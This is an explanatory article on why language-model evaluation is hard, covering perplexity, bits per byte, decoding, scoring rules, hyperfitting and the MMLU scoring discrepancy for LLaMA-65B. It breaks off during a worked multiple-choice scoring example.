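# Why language-model quality is hard to measure, even with full access to weights and logits

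## What a language model's probabilities give and what a quality score needs

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chatbots, coding assistants and most AI agents run on language models. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has the weights can compute the exact probability the model gives to any sentence. Evaluation means finding out how good the model is, including how often it answers correctly, whether its code runs and whether people find its writing useful. People use the scores to compare models, decide whether one is fit for release and argue over what rules it needs. With full access to the weights, part of evaluation is a matter of calculation, but the rest needs information that the weights do not hold.

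### Tokens, logits and the probability of a string

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Developers choose the size of the vocabulary. Computers store text in bytes, and an English letter takes one byte. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained one family of models on the 256 possible bytes and another on a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, where a typical token covers about four bytes.

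The same text can usually be split into tokens in more than one way. *Objective vs. Search* (Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel, 2026) gives the example of a vocabulary that contains "a", "aa" and "aaa". The string "aaa" could then be one token, "a" followed by "aa", "aa" followed by "a", or three single letters. The tokenizer produces one of these splits, and evaluators conventionally score only that one, so "the probability of a string" strictly means the probability of one way of splitting it.

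Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary had only two tokens, logits of 1 and 0 would become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of a whole answer y, with tokens y₁ to y_N, after a prompt x (the text that the user supplies):

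P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

For y to be a complete answer rather than the beginning of one, its last token must be the end-of-text marker. Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to store, so in practice one adds their logarithms. The sum is the log-likelihood of the answer. The procedure that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* is to join the prompt and answer, run the model once on the combined text, convert the logits at the answer's positions into log-probabilities, select the values for the tokens that actually occur, and add them up. One run is enough because the model returns its predictions for all positions at once. Companies that offer a model only over the internet often withhold these numbers, but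 anyone with the weights can compute all of them.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

Long texts have lower probabilities than short ones, so comparisons need an average. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, and bits per byte divides the same total, in bits, by the length of the text in bytes:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) )

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

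Here N is the number of tokens and B the number of bytes. Lower is better for both measures, in the sense that the model gave the text higher probability.

Suppose a tokenizer cuts a 12-byte text into three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The text then has probability 1/64, which is 6 bits. That makes 2 bits per token, a perplexity of 2² = 4, and 6/12 = 0.5 bits per byte. Now suppose a second model cuts the same text into six tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. The text still has probability 1/64, but the perplexity is now 2 because the same 6 bits are divided among twice as many tokens. This is why perplexities under different tokenizers cannot be compared.

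An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over the vocabulary, so its perplexity roughly equals the vocabulary size, or 256 for bytes and 49,152 for the larger vocabulary above.

Bits per byte, which is 0.5 for both models in the calculation, is nearly but not entirely independent of the tokenizer. Biderman and colleagues, like much of the field, recommend it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, applied the untrained-model test to it as well. An untrained byte model scores exactly 8 bits per byte. An untrained model with 49,152 tokens of four bytes each scores about 3.9, because its tokenizer has already merged common sequences of letters into single tokens, so even guessing tokens at random favours ordinary text. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that a vocabulary of about 24,000 gave the best untrained score.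 Two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. They also proved that no metric can make all untrained models tie if it ranks the true distribution above all others and gives identical predictions identical scores. The problem does not arise between models that share a tokenizer.

Averaging can also hide errors, and changing the unit doesn't fix this. One badly predicted bit in a thousand makes a copied string wrong but adds only a thousandth of its penalty to the average. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied the task of copying a string of zeros and ones in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They proved, for a wide class of models, that if a model copies some endless string with complete certainty, there are other strings it copies wrongly even though the logarithm of its perplexity on them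 approaches zero as they get longer. They also tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on a row of zeros and a row of zeros ending in a one. As the rows grew, the chance of a correct copy fell sharply for the second row while the two perplexities became closer, though the measurements were noisy because the model sometimes predicted an early end to the line.

### Producing text and scoring it

To generate text, the software chooses a token at each step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5,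 and 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, so greedy decoding is also called "temperature zero".

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable string. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. Each string beginning with A then has probability 0.3, and the string beginning with B has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A first, so it misses the most probable string.

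A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. HumanEval, for instance, has 164 programming problems and scores the model's programs by running them against tests. An evaluation harness is the software that turns the tasks into prompts, runs the model and scores its output. Biderman and colleagues maintain a widely used one, lm-eval. The scoring rule in the harness converts probabilities or text into right or wrong, or into a grade, and reasonable people have written different rules for the same benchmark.

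In measurement theory, reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same number, and validity is the degree to which that number reflects the quality people take it to measure. A multiple-choice medical exam could give a model the same score on every run and still be a poor guide to how the model would advise a patient. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments issued by NIST, the US standards institute, described consistent methods for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as only just emerging.

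### The sum over all outputs

What an evaluator usually wants is the quality to expect from a model on a given prompt. Write p(y) for the probability that the model produces output y, and q(y) for how good that output is. Then

expected quality = Σ p(y) × q(y), summed over every possible output y

For an exam question, q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the sum is the chance that the model gets it right. For an essay, q might be a grade. The weights give the exact p(y) for any single output, but the sum has two problems.

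One is its length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, strings of just 20 tokens. A machine that had scored a billion billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have done about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. There is no general shortcut either. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) contrasts neural models with Markov chains, an older kind of model in which the next token depends only on the current one. In a Markov chain, all histories that end in the same token give the same probabilities for what follows, so they can be merged. Finding the probability of a particular token K steps ahead then takes on the order of K × V² operations for a vocabulary of size V. For 20 steps and 100,000 tokens that is 2 × 10¹¹, which a computer can do easily. A modern language model's predictions depend on the entire history,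 so histories can't be merged this way, and the number of operations needed for the exact answer grows like V to the power K−1.

Sampling avoids this problem. An evaluator can have the model produce, say, a hundred outputs, grade them and average the grades. This estimate is unbiased, and its random error shrinks as more outputs are sampled. Some questions allow more efficient sampling. Boyd and colleagues estimated the probability that a sentence written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would end within a given number of tokens. By restricting each step to the tokens that the question allowed and then correcting for the restriction, they cut the variance of the estimate sixfold for the same amount of computing. Their method requires an event that can be described token by token, such as the end of a sentence. The correctness of an answer generally can't be described that way, so the evaluator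 still has to sample whole outputs and grade them.

Grading is the other problem, because the model does not contain q. The weights determine how likely the model is to produce a text, but not whether the text is true, whether a program does what the customer wanted, or whether a joke is funny. One can ask the model to judge its own answer, but that judgment is another output, and someone then has to establish how good such judgments are. A larger computer would help with the sum, but q would still have to come from outside the model, whether from an answer key, a test such as running the code, a person, or another model.

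### Competing wordings

The two problems meet in even very simple questions. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with these probabilities, and that the remaining 0.05 is scattered thinly over thousands of other strings, all wrong:

| Output | Probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.28 | no |
| "Canberra" | 0.25 | yes |
| "It is Canberra" | 0.22 | yes |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.20 | yes |

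The most probable single string, "Sydney", is wrong, but the three correct wordings have a combined probability of 0.67, so sampling at temperature 1 gives the right answer 67% of the time. Greedy decoding gives "Sydney" every time and scores zero. Sampling at temperature 0.1 gives the right answer about 31% of the time. All three figures are correct for the same model and differ only because the decoding settings differ.

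Holtzman, West and colleagues named the effect in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). Different ways of writing the same thing compete for a fixed amount of probability. Their main example is a multiple-choice question about what to use for submerging oneself in water, where the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may well put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that is not listed, and less on "Whirlpool bath" than on "Puddle". In another example, GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the correct option was written "U.S. of A." Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability by its probability without the question, which is one of several scoring rules in use.

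*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that the competition cannot change which option wins if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If an exam offers only "Canberra" and "Sydney", the gap is 0.03 and the probability elsewhere is 0.47, so the competition can make the wrong option win, and in this case it does.

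When the answer key contains only one wording, the log-likelihood in this example mostly measures phrasing. "Canberra" has probability 0.25, which gives a negative log-likelihood of 2 bits. Schaeffer and Koyejo split such a loss into three terms. The first, for giving a recognisable answer at all, is 0.07 bits, because the model does so with probability 0.95. The second, for choosing Canberra over Sydney, is 0.50 bits. The third, for choosing the one-word phrasing over the other two, is 1.42 bits, nearly three quarters of the total. A second model that said "Canberra" with probability 0.40 and "Sydney" with 0.55 would have a lower loss, 1.32 bits, but would be right 40% of the time instead of 67%.

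Some evidence suggests that this happens outside toy examples. Schaeffer and Koyejo took 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, and compared their bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks with their scores on those benchmarks. If fewer bits meant better answers, the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.30 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and weaker on the other three, down to +0.02 on a test of grammar. Scores differed little more between tokenizers than between repeated runs, which would weaken any correlation, but the grammar test was the least noisy of the four and showed the weakest correlation. Schaeffer and Koyejo also proved that a score cannot ignore wording if its only best prediction is the true distribution over exact strings.

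A natural next step is to add up the probabilities of strings that mean the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) expresses this as a "collapsing function", which takes a prompt and an output and returns a class, so that all three Canberra strings fall into the same class. The mathematics works for any such function but does not supply one. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) therefore treats the model's distribution over meanings as unknown, and estimates it by generating many answers and grouping those that say the same thing. The grouping still requires a way to judge whether two answers match in meaning. Searching for the word "Canberra" would nearly work for the three phrasings, although it would also accept "not Canberra". A word search could not tell whether two explanations of why a bridge collapsed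 say the same thing.

### The Key Problem

Evaluators would like to detect automatically when two texts say the same thing in different words, but the best automatic tools for this are language models, which are what they are trying to evaluate. Biderman and colleagues called this the Key Problem in 2024 and sorted the responses of the time into three kinds. The first was to make the question closed-ended by offering multiple-choice options, requiring an exact match with a reference answer, or, in the rare cases where one exists, using a mechanical check such as a program's tests. These scores are cheap and repeatable, but they measure performance only on the closed version of the task, and a model can fail on the format even when it has the right answer. The second was to have software grade free text. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares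 with a reference, so they give good paraphrases low scores, and the language models that had begun to replace them as graders had known faults too. The third was to use human graders, who are slow and expensive and also make mistakes, particularly about facts.

The problem has eased somewhat since then. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes two jobs for a grading model. Deciding unaided whether an answer is correct requires knowledge of the subject, while deciding whether it matches a reference answer requires only reading comprehension. On the matching job, even fairly small recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. A grader can therefore be much weaker than the model it grades, which removes much of the circularity in the 2024 formulation. But somebody still has to write the reference,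 and for some tasks one reference is not enough. If the task is to construct a network with a given property, many different networks can be correct, and checking the property directly can be easier than comparing the answer with a reference.

Some of the circularity remains in practice. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro to judge whether free-text answers to news questions were equivalent to the reference answers, and Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the chatbots being evaluated. The three judges disagreed most over Russian and French answers that paraphrased heavily, and over answers that included the fact in a longer explanation. In both cases the wording differs from the reference, but the meaning may be the same. News questions are a favourable case because each has a factual answer. A short story has no single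 reference answer, so q has to come from readers.

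## Text that readers prefer from models with worse perplexity

Perplexity is much easier to obtain than readers' judgments, but it measures how well a model predicts human writing, and a model that predicts worse can produce text that readers prefer. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (Carlsson, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of training a model that makes its perplexity on unseen text about eight times worse, while readers like its writing considerably more.

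### The hyperfitting experiment

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, then often fine-tune it on a much smaller one. They normally stop before the model memorises the smaller collection, because its predictions of other text then get worse. Carlsson and colleagues deliberately continued past that point. They trained each model 20 times over on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, changing the weights only slightly at each of the 5,000 updates, until the model predicted the passages almost perfectly. They call this hyperfitting, and applied it to TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), DeepSeek 7B, and the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights.

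The test used 300 human-written texts of 256 tokens, 100 each from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News. The model received the first 32 tokens of each text and continued it by greedy decoding. Hired English speakers then saw the opening with the original continuation and the model's, in random order, and picked the better one or called it a tie. Three people judged each pair. The score is the share of judgments in which the model's continuation won or tied. A shorter version of the test used only 96 new tokens.

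| Model and decoding | Perplexity on the 300 texts | Score, 96 new tokens | Score, 224 new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, greedy | 13.1 | 35.0% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, nucleus sampling | 13.1 | 50.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B hyperfitted, greedy | 103 | 50.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, greedy | 9.7 | 48.7% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B hyperfitted, greedy | not reported | 55.9% | 52.4% |

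On the longer texts, the hyperfitted 8B model scored 17 points higher than the same model before tuning, and higher than an unmodified model almost nine times its size. Ties count in the model's favour, so these scores slightly overstate how often readers preferred the models' text. The hyperfitted model scored 42.9%, so readers still strictly preferred the human original 57.1% of the time.

The lead over nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from a shortlist of probable ones, is less certain. With Llama 8B, it is 4.4 points on the longer texts and zero on the shorter ones. Each score is based on 900 judgments of 300 texts, so the typical chance error in a difference between two scores is between 2 and 4 points, depending on how much the three readers of each text agree. The gaps for DeepSeek (9.6 points) and TinyLlama (13.2) are larger and in the same direction.

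A model that has memorised 2,000 passages might recite them. Carlsson and colleagues therefore measured the longest run of tokens that each output shared with the training passages. It averaged 5.8 tokens for the hyperfitted Llama 8B and 4.0 for the unmodified one. The longest run in any output was 37 tokens, so some recitation occurred, but fewer than 2% of outputs had a run of more than 10. They also repeated the human comparison with a filter that stopped the model from continuing a training passage once its last five tokens matched that passage. The 8B model's score fell only from 42.9% to 41.2%.

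The choice of training passages mattered more than the filter, and nobody has explained why. In a further comparison on the longer texts, Llama 8B scored 41% after hyperfitting on fiction, 51% after Wikipedia and 66% after BBC News. The version tuned on news did best on all three kinds of text, including fiction. Even training on the same 2,000 passages in a different order changed the model's top-ranked token at about 30% of positions.

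Hyperfitting also lowered Llama 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 66.6% to 60.2% when the prompt contained five worked examples. Raters only had to say which continuation they preferred, so the text they favoured was not necessarily more accurate. One of the prompts concerned the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution, which made electors vote separately for president and vice president. The unmodified model's continuation explained this correctly, but described its subject, a senator who died in 1806, as serving in the War of 1812. The hyperfitted model's continuation reads smoothly, but wrongly describes the amendment as correcting a "three-fifths rule" that favoured small states.

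### Repetition in high-probability text

The unmodified models scored badly largely because greedy decoding made them repeat themselves. When TinyLlama continued a story about a man remembering a holiday, it wrote that he was planning to announce that he was going to be a father, then repeated that sentence until it reached the length limit.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had measured the problem on GPT-2 Large six years earlier, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods and computed the perplexity of each passage under GPT-2 itself. The figures of 13.1 and 103 above are instead for human-written text. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

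| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search keeps several partial texts going at once to look for more probable texts than greedy decoding finds. Its output looks less repetitive here largely because its texts were shorter. Text from both methods had far lower perplexity under GPT-2 than human writing did. Each repetition of a phrase raises the model's probability of repeating it again, so loops sustain themselves. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect for nearly every phrase they tried, including phrases of random words.

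They conjectured that the cause lies in human language, because people avoid stating the obvious and so often don't choose the most predictable words. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argued instead that training a model to maximise likelihood makes it give too much probability to repeats and common words. They reduced the repetition by adding a penalty for these to the training objective, and perplexity stayed about the same. Carlsson and colleagues later found that an image model trained to predict the next piece of a picture also falls into repeating patterns under greedy decoding, which counts against explanations that depend on language. Researchers still don't agree on the cause.

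Sampling from all tokens can produce nonsense that perplexity barely reflects. Suppose a model predicts well except that at each step it spreads 1% of its probability over tokens that make no sense in context. This raises its perplexity on human text by only about 1%, but a passage of 200 sampled tokens has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of containing at least one such token, and the model has to continue from it.

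Nucleus sampling, introduced by Holtzman and colleagues, cuts off this tail. At each step, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and samples. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and p is 0.9, the first three remain, with probabilities of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. The more obvious the next word is, the fewer tokens remain. Carlsson and colleagues used p = 0.9 with a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 50 candidates. In the GPT-2 tests, 8.86% of passages were repetitive at a temperature of 0.7 with a limit of 40 candidates, so a better sampling setting might have narrowed the gap that Carlsson and colleagues found.

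In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had 146 crowdworkers rate the quality of 100 GPT-2 continuations chosen to cover a wide range of log-likelihoods. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the researchers named the likelihood trap. After an opening about the Atlanta Falcons, a sensible continuation about the team's players had a log-likelihood of −74, while one that soon went back to copying the opening had −14.

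Likelihood was a fair guide to quality below the turning point. Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples fell beyond it, so a decoder mostly gets there by favoring probable text. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low quality of ordinary samples to the training loss, which heavily penalizes a model for giving good text a low probability but penalizes it only a little for giving some bad text a high one.

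Some newer models still get stuck in loops. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave problems from a school mathematics contest to open models that write out long chains of reasoning. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose outputs it was trained on looped in 4%. Several instruction-tuned models that do not write long reasoning rarely looped.

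### Why hyperfitting raises perplexity

Perplexity on the 300 texts depends on the probability a model gives to words someone else chose. The unmodified Llama 8B gave its most likely next token an average probability of 48%, while the hyperfitted version averaged 74%. The hyperfitted model often puts nearly all the probability on a single token, including where the author wrote something else.

Two models may write equally well but have very different perplexities. Suppose a sentence has four equally good next words. A model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4 on that word, whichever one the author picked. A second model gives 0.97 to one of the four and 0.01 to each of the others. It also produces a good word every time, but three authors in four will have chosen one of the other three, on which its perplexity is 100. Over many such sentences, its perplexity is about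 32.

Carlsson and colleagues give an example from a news text. The hyperfitted model gave "Manchester" a probability near zero, but after that word appeared, it gave "United" a probability of 92.8%. Neither word occurs in the fiction it had memorised, so it learned the pairing in its original training, and hyperfitting added only the extreme confidence.

The hyperfitted model's confidence explains its perplexity but not its better writing. Lowering the temperature also concentrates the probability, but it never changes which token ranks first, so greedy decoding would produce the same text. Hyperfitting must therefore change the order. *Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on TinyLlama with a longer version of the recipe. It measured variety as the number of different tokens divided by the total. The original model scored 0.40, and still scored 0.40 when its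 temperature was lowered to match the hyperfitted model's confidence. The hyperfitted model scored 0.68. In 43% of steps, it chose a different token from the one the original ranked first, and about one in eight of the tokens it chose had ranked below tenth in the original.

The size of the effect varies. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same treatment raised the ratio from 0.32 to 0.43 and hardly reduced the share of repeated word pairs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that varied text need not make sense, since a random list of words would score very well. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the new first choices are good because very low training loss teaches a model to rank an acceptable token first, but this remains a hypothesis.

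Li and colleagues also report that while perplexity on held-out text climbed, the share of held-out tokens that the model's top prediction got wrong stayed roughly level. This helps to separate the causes, because it shows that the model's predictions were about as accurate as before but much more confident.

### Accuracy, confidence and a theorem about copying

The effect of confidence is easiest to calculate for yes-or-no questions. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that answers a fraction a of them correctly and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1−γ. When it is right, the correct answer had probability 1−γ, and when it is wrong, the correct answer had only γ. The logarithm of its perplexity is therefore

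log-perplexity = −a·log(1−γ) − (1−a)·log γ

With natural logarithms, this gives the following values for four imaginary models.

| Accuracy a | Confidence 1−γ | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

A developer choosing between the first two models by perplexity would pick the one that is right 80% of the time over the one that is right 90% of the time. Nearly all of the second model's 0.69 comes from its wrong answers, each of which has a loss of −log 0.001, or 6.9. At that confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 93% to match the first model. Too little confidence can also make a more accurate model score worse, as in the last row. For any given accuracy, the formula gives its lowest value when confidence equals accuracy, so the score depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy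 as well as on the accuracy itself.

In this simple setting, raising the temperature to about 3.1 easily fixes the fault. It lowers the second model's confidence from 0.999 to 0.90 and its log-perplexity from 0.69 to 0.33, without changing any answers. But choosing that temperature requires questions with known answers, which could be used to measure accuracy directly.

Real models don't have one fixed confidence, so Veličković and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a small model to say whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, perplexity ranked the copies well, with a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and score. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, meaning that copies with worse perplexity tended to score higher. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities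 and was among the most confident. The experiment covers only one small model and one artificial task, but the ranking failed on inputs unlike the training data, and evaluators often want to know how a model will do on such inputs.

Their theorem, which the copying test with Gemma illustrated, concerns a separate weakness, perplexity's averaging. It covers transformers (the standard design of language model) that read from left to right and encode each token's position with values in a bounded range, as most current methods do. It assumes greedy decoding and software that keeps every probability above some tiny minimum. It also assumes that for at least one endless string of zeros and ones, the model can copy the opening stretch, however long, always giving the right bit a probability above one half by some fixed margin.

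If one bit is flipped in a long enough prefix of that string, the model still predicts the old bit at the changed position, so its copy is wrong. This follows from an earlier result that such a model makes almost the same predictions for two inputs that end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their symbols. Even if the model gave the correct bit a probability of one in a billion, the penalty would be about 20.7, which adds only 0.0002 to the average over 100,000 bits. The perplexities on the original and changed strings therefore converge as the strings get longer.

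The theorem guarantees that such failures exist for long enough strings. It does not establish how long the strings must be, or how often similar failures occur in ordinary use. The argument would also apply to many other scores that average over tokens.

### Predicting text and writing it

Perplexity is still a valid measure of how well a model predicts existing text. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) splits the average penalty on a fixed set of human texts into the unpredictability of the texts themselves, which is the same for every model, and the distance between the model's predictions and the true distribution of such texts. So if two models use the same tokens, the one with lower perplexity is closer to that distribution. The hyperfitted Llama 8B is a worse predictor than the unmodified model. A program that used it to compress the 300 texts would need about 6.7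 bits per token, compared with 3.7 for the unmodified model.

Some researchers let a model write and then measure the perplexity of its output under a second model. This is common practice for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens in parallel and whose exact probabilities are generally impractical to compute. The first part of the split is then the unpredictability of the model's own output, which the model can lower by writing less varied text. A program that always outputs the second model's single most probable text would get the best possible score. Franca and Tong built a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens, beginning with a comma and "the". It scored 19.6, slightly better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion weights.

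Repetition also lowers perplexity. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022), Wang, Deng and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each sentence in a set of good Wikipedia sentences twelve times, and the average perplexity under GPT-2 fell from 412 to 4.8. The same happens with text from trained models. In one comparison in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026), one model's outputs had 4.6 times lower perplexity than a rival's but were judged no better, and they often repeated chunks of sensible sentences.

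Carlsson and colleagues conclude that perplexity does not correlate with the ability to write at length, but their own figures are more mixed. Llama 70B had the lowest perplexity and the highest reader score on the longer texts, both among the four unmodified models and among the four hyperfitted ones. Between model families, lower perplexity sometimes went with a lower score. Unmodified DeepSeek had slightly lower perplexity than unmodified Llama 8B on the opening 32 tokens (34 against 36) but a lower score (17.1% against 25.6%), and hyperfitted TinyLlama had lower perplexity than hyperfitted DeepSeek (467 against 545) but a score 11 points lower. Perplexity was at best a rough guide among models with the same kind of training, though separate evidence shows that lower loss tends to go with better benchmark results. All four hyperfitted models had higher perplexity than their unmodified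 versions but also higher reader scores.

Hyperfitting is an extreme case, but ordinary chat training seems to have a milder effect of the same kind. Carlsson and colleagues compared DeepSeek 7B with its developers' chat version. The chat model had worse perplexity on the opening 32 tokens (49, compared with 34 for the base model), but it repeated itself less. Near the end of the longer greedy continuations, 56% of its tokens were distinct, compared with 32% for the base model.

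## One test, one model and three scores: LLaMA-65B on MMLU

A multiple-choice exam has an answer key, so it can be scored without perplexity or human readers, but scoring still requires a rule for deciding which option the model chose. In 2023, three programs with different rules gave LLaMA-65B, an open-weight model from Meta, scores of 63.7%, 63.6% and 48.8% on the same MMLU questions.

MMLU has 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that users of the company's public ranking of open models noticed that LLaMA's MMLU score was much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face staff then ran eight models through three programs. The first was the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, which Meta had adapted for its paper. The second was HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite. The third was the January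 2023 version of lm-eval, the harness from the non-profit EleutherAI, which had produced the leaderboard's scores.

### Three prompts and three scoring rules

All three programs show the model five solved examples, then the question, then the options lettered A to D, then the word "Answer:". The prompts differ only in small details.

| Part of the prompt | Berkeley code | HELM | lm-eval |
|---|---|---|---|
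| Opening line | names the subject | the same, plus an extra space | none |
| Before the question | nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | nothing | nothing | "Choices:" |

The scoring rules differ much more. The Berkeley code compares the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token after the prompt. It counts the most probable of the four as the model's answer, even if another token is more probable. In Hugging Face's example, a biology question, the model's top token is "Zygote", but the model still gets the mark if the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

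HELM has the model generate text and compares it with the correct letter. A model that writes "Zygote" gets no mark.

The version of lm-eval that the leaderboard used computed the log-likelihood of each complete answer, including both letter and text, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". It took the answer with the highest log-likelihood as the model's choice. Evaluators could also divide each log-likelihood by the number of tokens to avoid penalizing long answers.

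| Model | Generated letter (HELM) | Letter probabilities (Berkeley) | Full answers (lm-eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3% | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.1% | 47.0% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9% | 35.1% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 35.0% |
| RedPajama 7B | 27.5% | 26.9% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

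Falcon-40B is third under the first two rules but first under full-answer scoring, where it beats LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of each score is only about 0.4 points, so chance doesn't explain LLaMA-65B's 15-point drop. The weakest models scored higher on full answers than on letters. GPT-NeoX-20B rose from barely above the 25% expected from guessing to 33.3%.

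HELM and the Berkeley code never differed by more than 2.4 points. The gap is probably small because each of the five solved examples ends in a letter, which makes a letter the likely next token. Chat-trained models behave differently.

The prompts also differed, so the table alone doesn't prove that the scoring rule was responsible, but later experiments make it very likely. Biderman and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, with the options listed, and changed only whether lm-eval scored the letters or the answer texts. When it scored the texts instead of the letters, Mistral-7B fell from 58.6% to 48.3% on MMLU and Falcon-7B rose from 25.4% to 29.1%, so the change again favored the weaker model.

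Volunteers soon rewrote lm-eval's MMLU task to match the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. Until then, someone who had trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B, tested it with lm-eval and compared the score with Meta's would have concluded that the training had gone badly wrong.

### One question under each rule

Suppose an exam asks what keeps the Moon in orbit, and the correct option is B. After "Answer:", an imaginary model assigns a probability of 0.40 to the word "The" and the probabilities below to the four letters. For simplicity, each letter and word is one token, and all words within an option have the same probability.

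| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of each word | Total penalty | Bits per token | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Magnetism | 0.20 | 0.5 | 3.32 bits | 1.66 | 0.277 |
| B. The gravitational attraction of the Earth | 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.93 bits | 0.56 | 0.089 |
| C. The push of the solar wind on the side facing the Sun | 0.08 | 0.9 | 5.47 bits | 0.42 | 0.098 |
| D. Air pressure | 0.02 | 0.5 | 7.64 bits | 2.55 | 0.509 |

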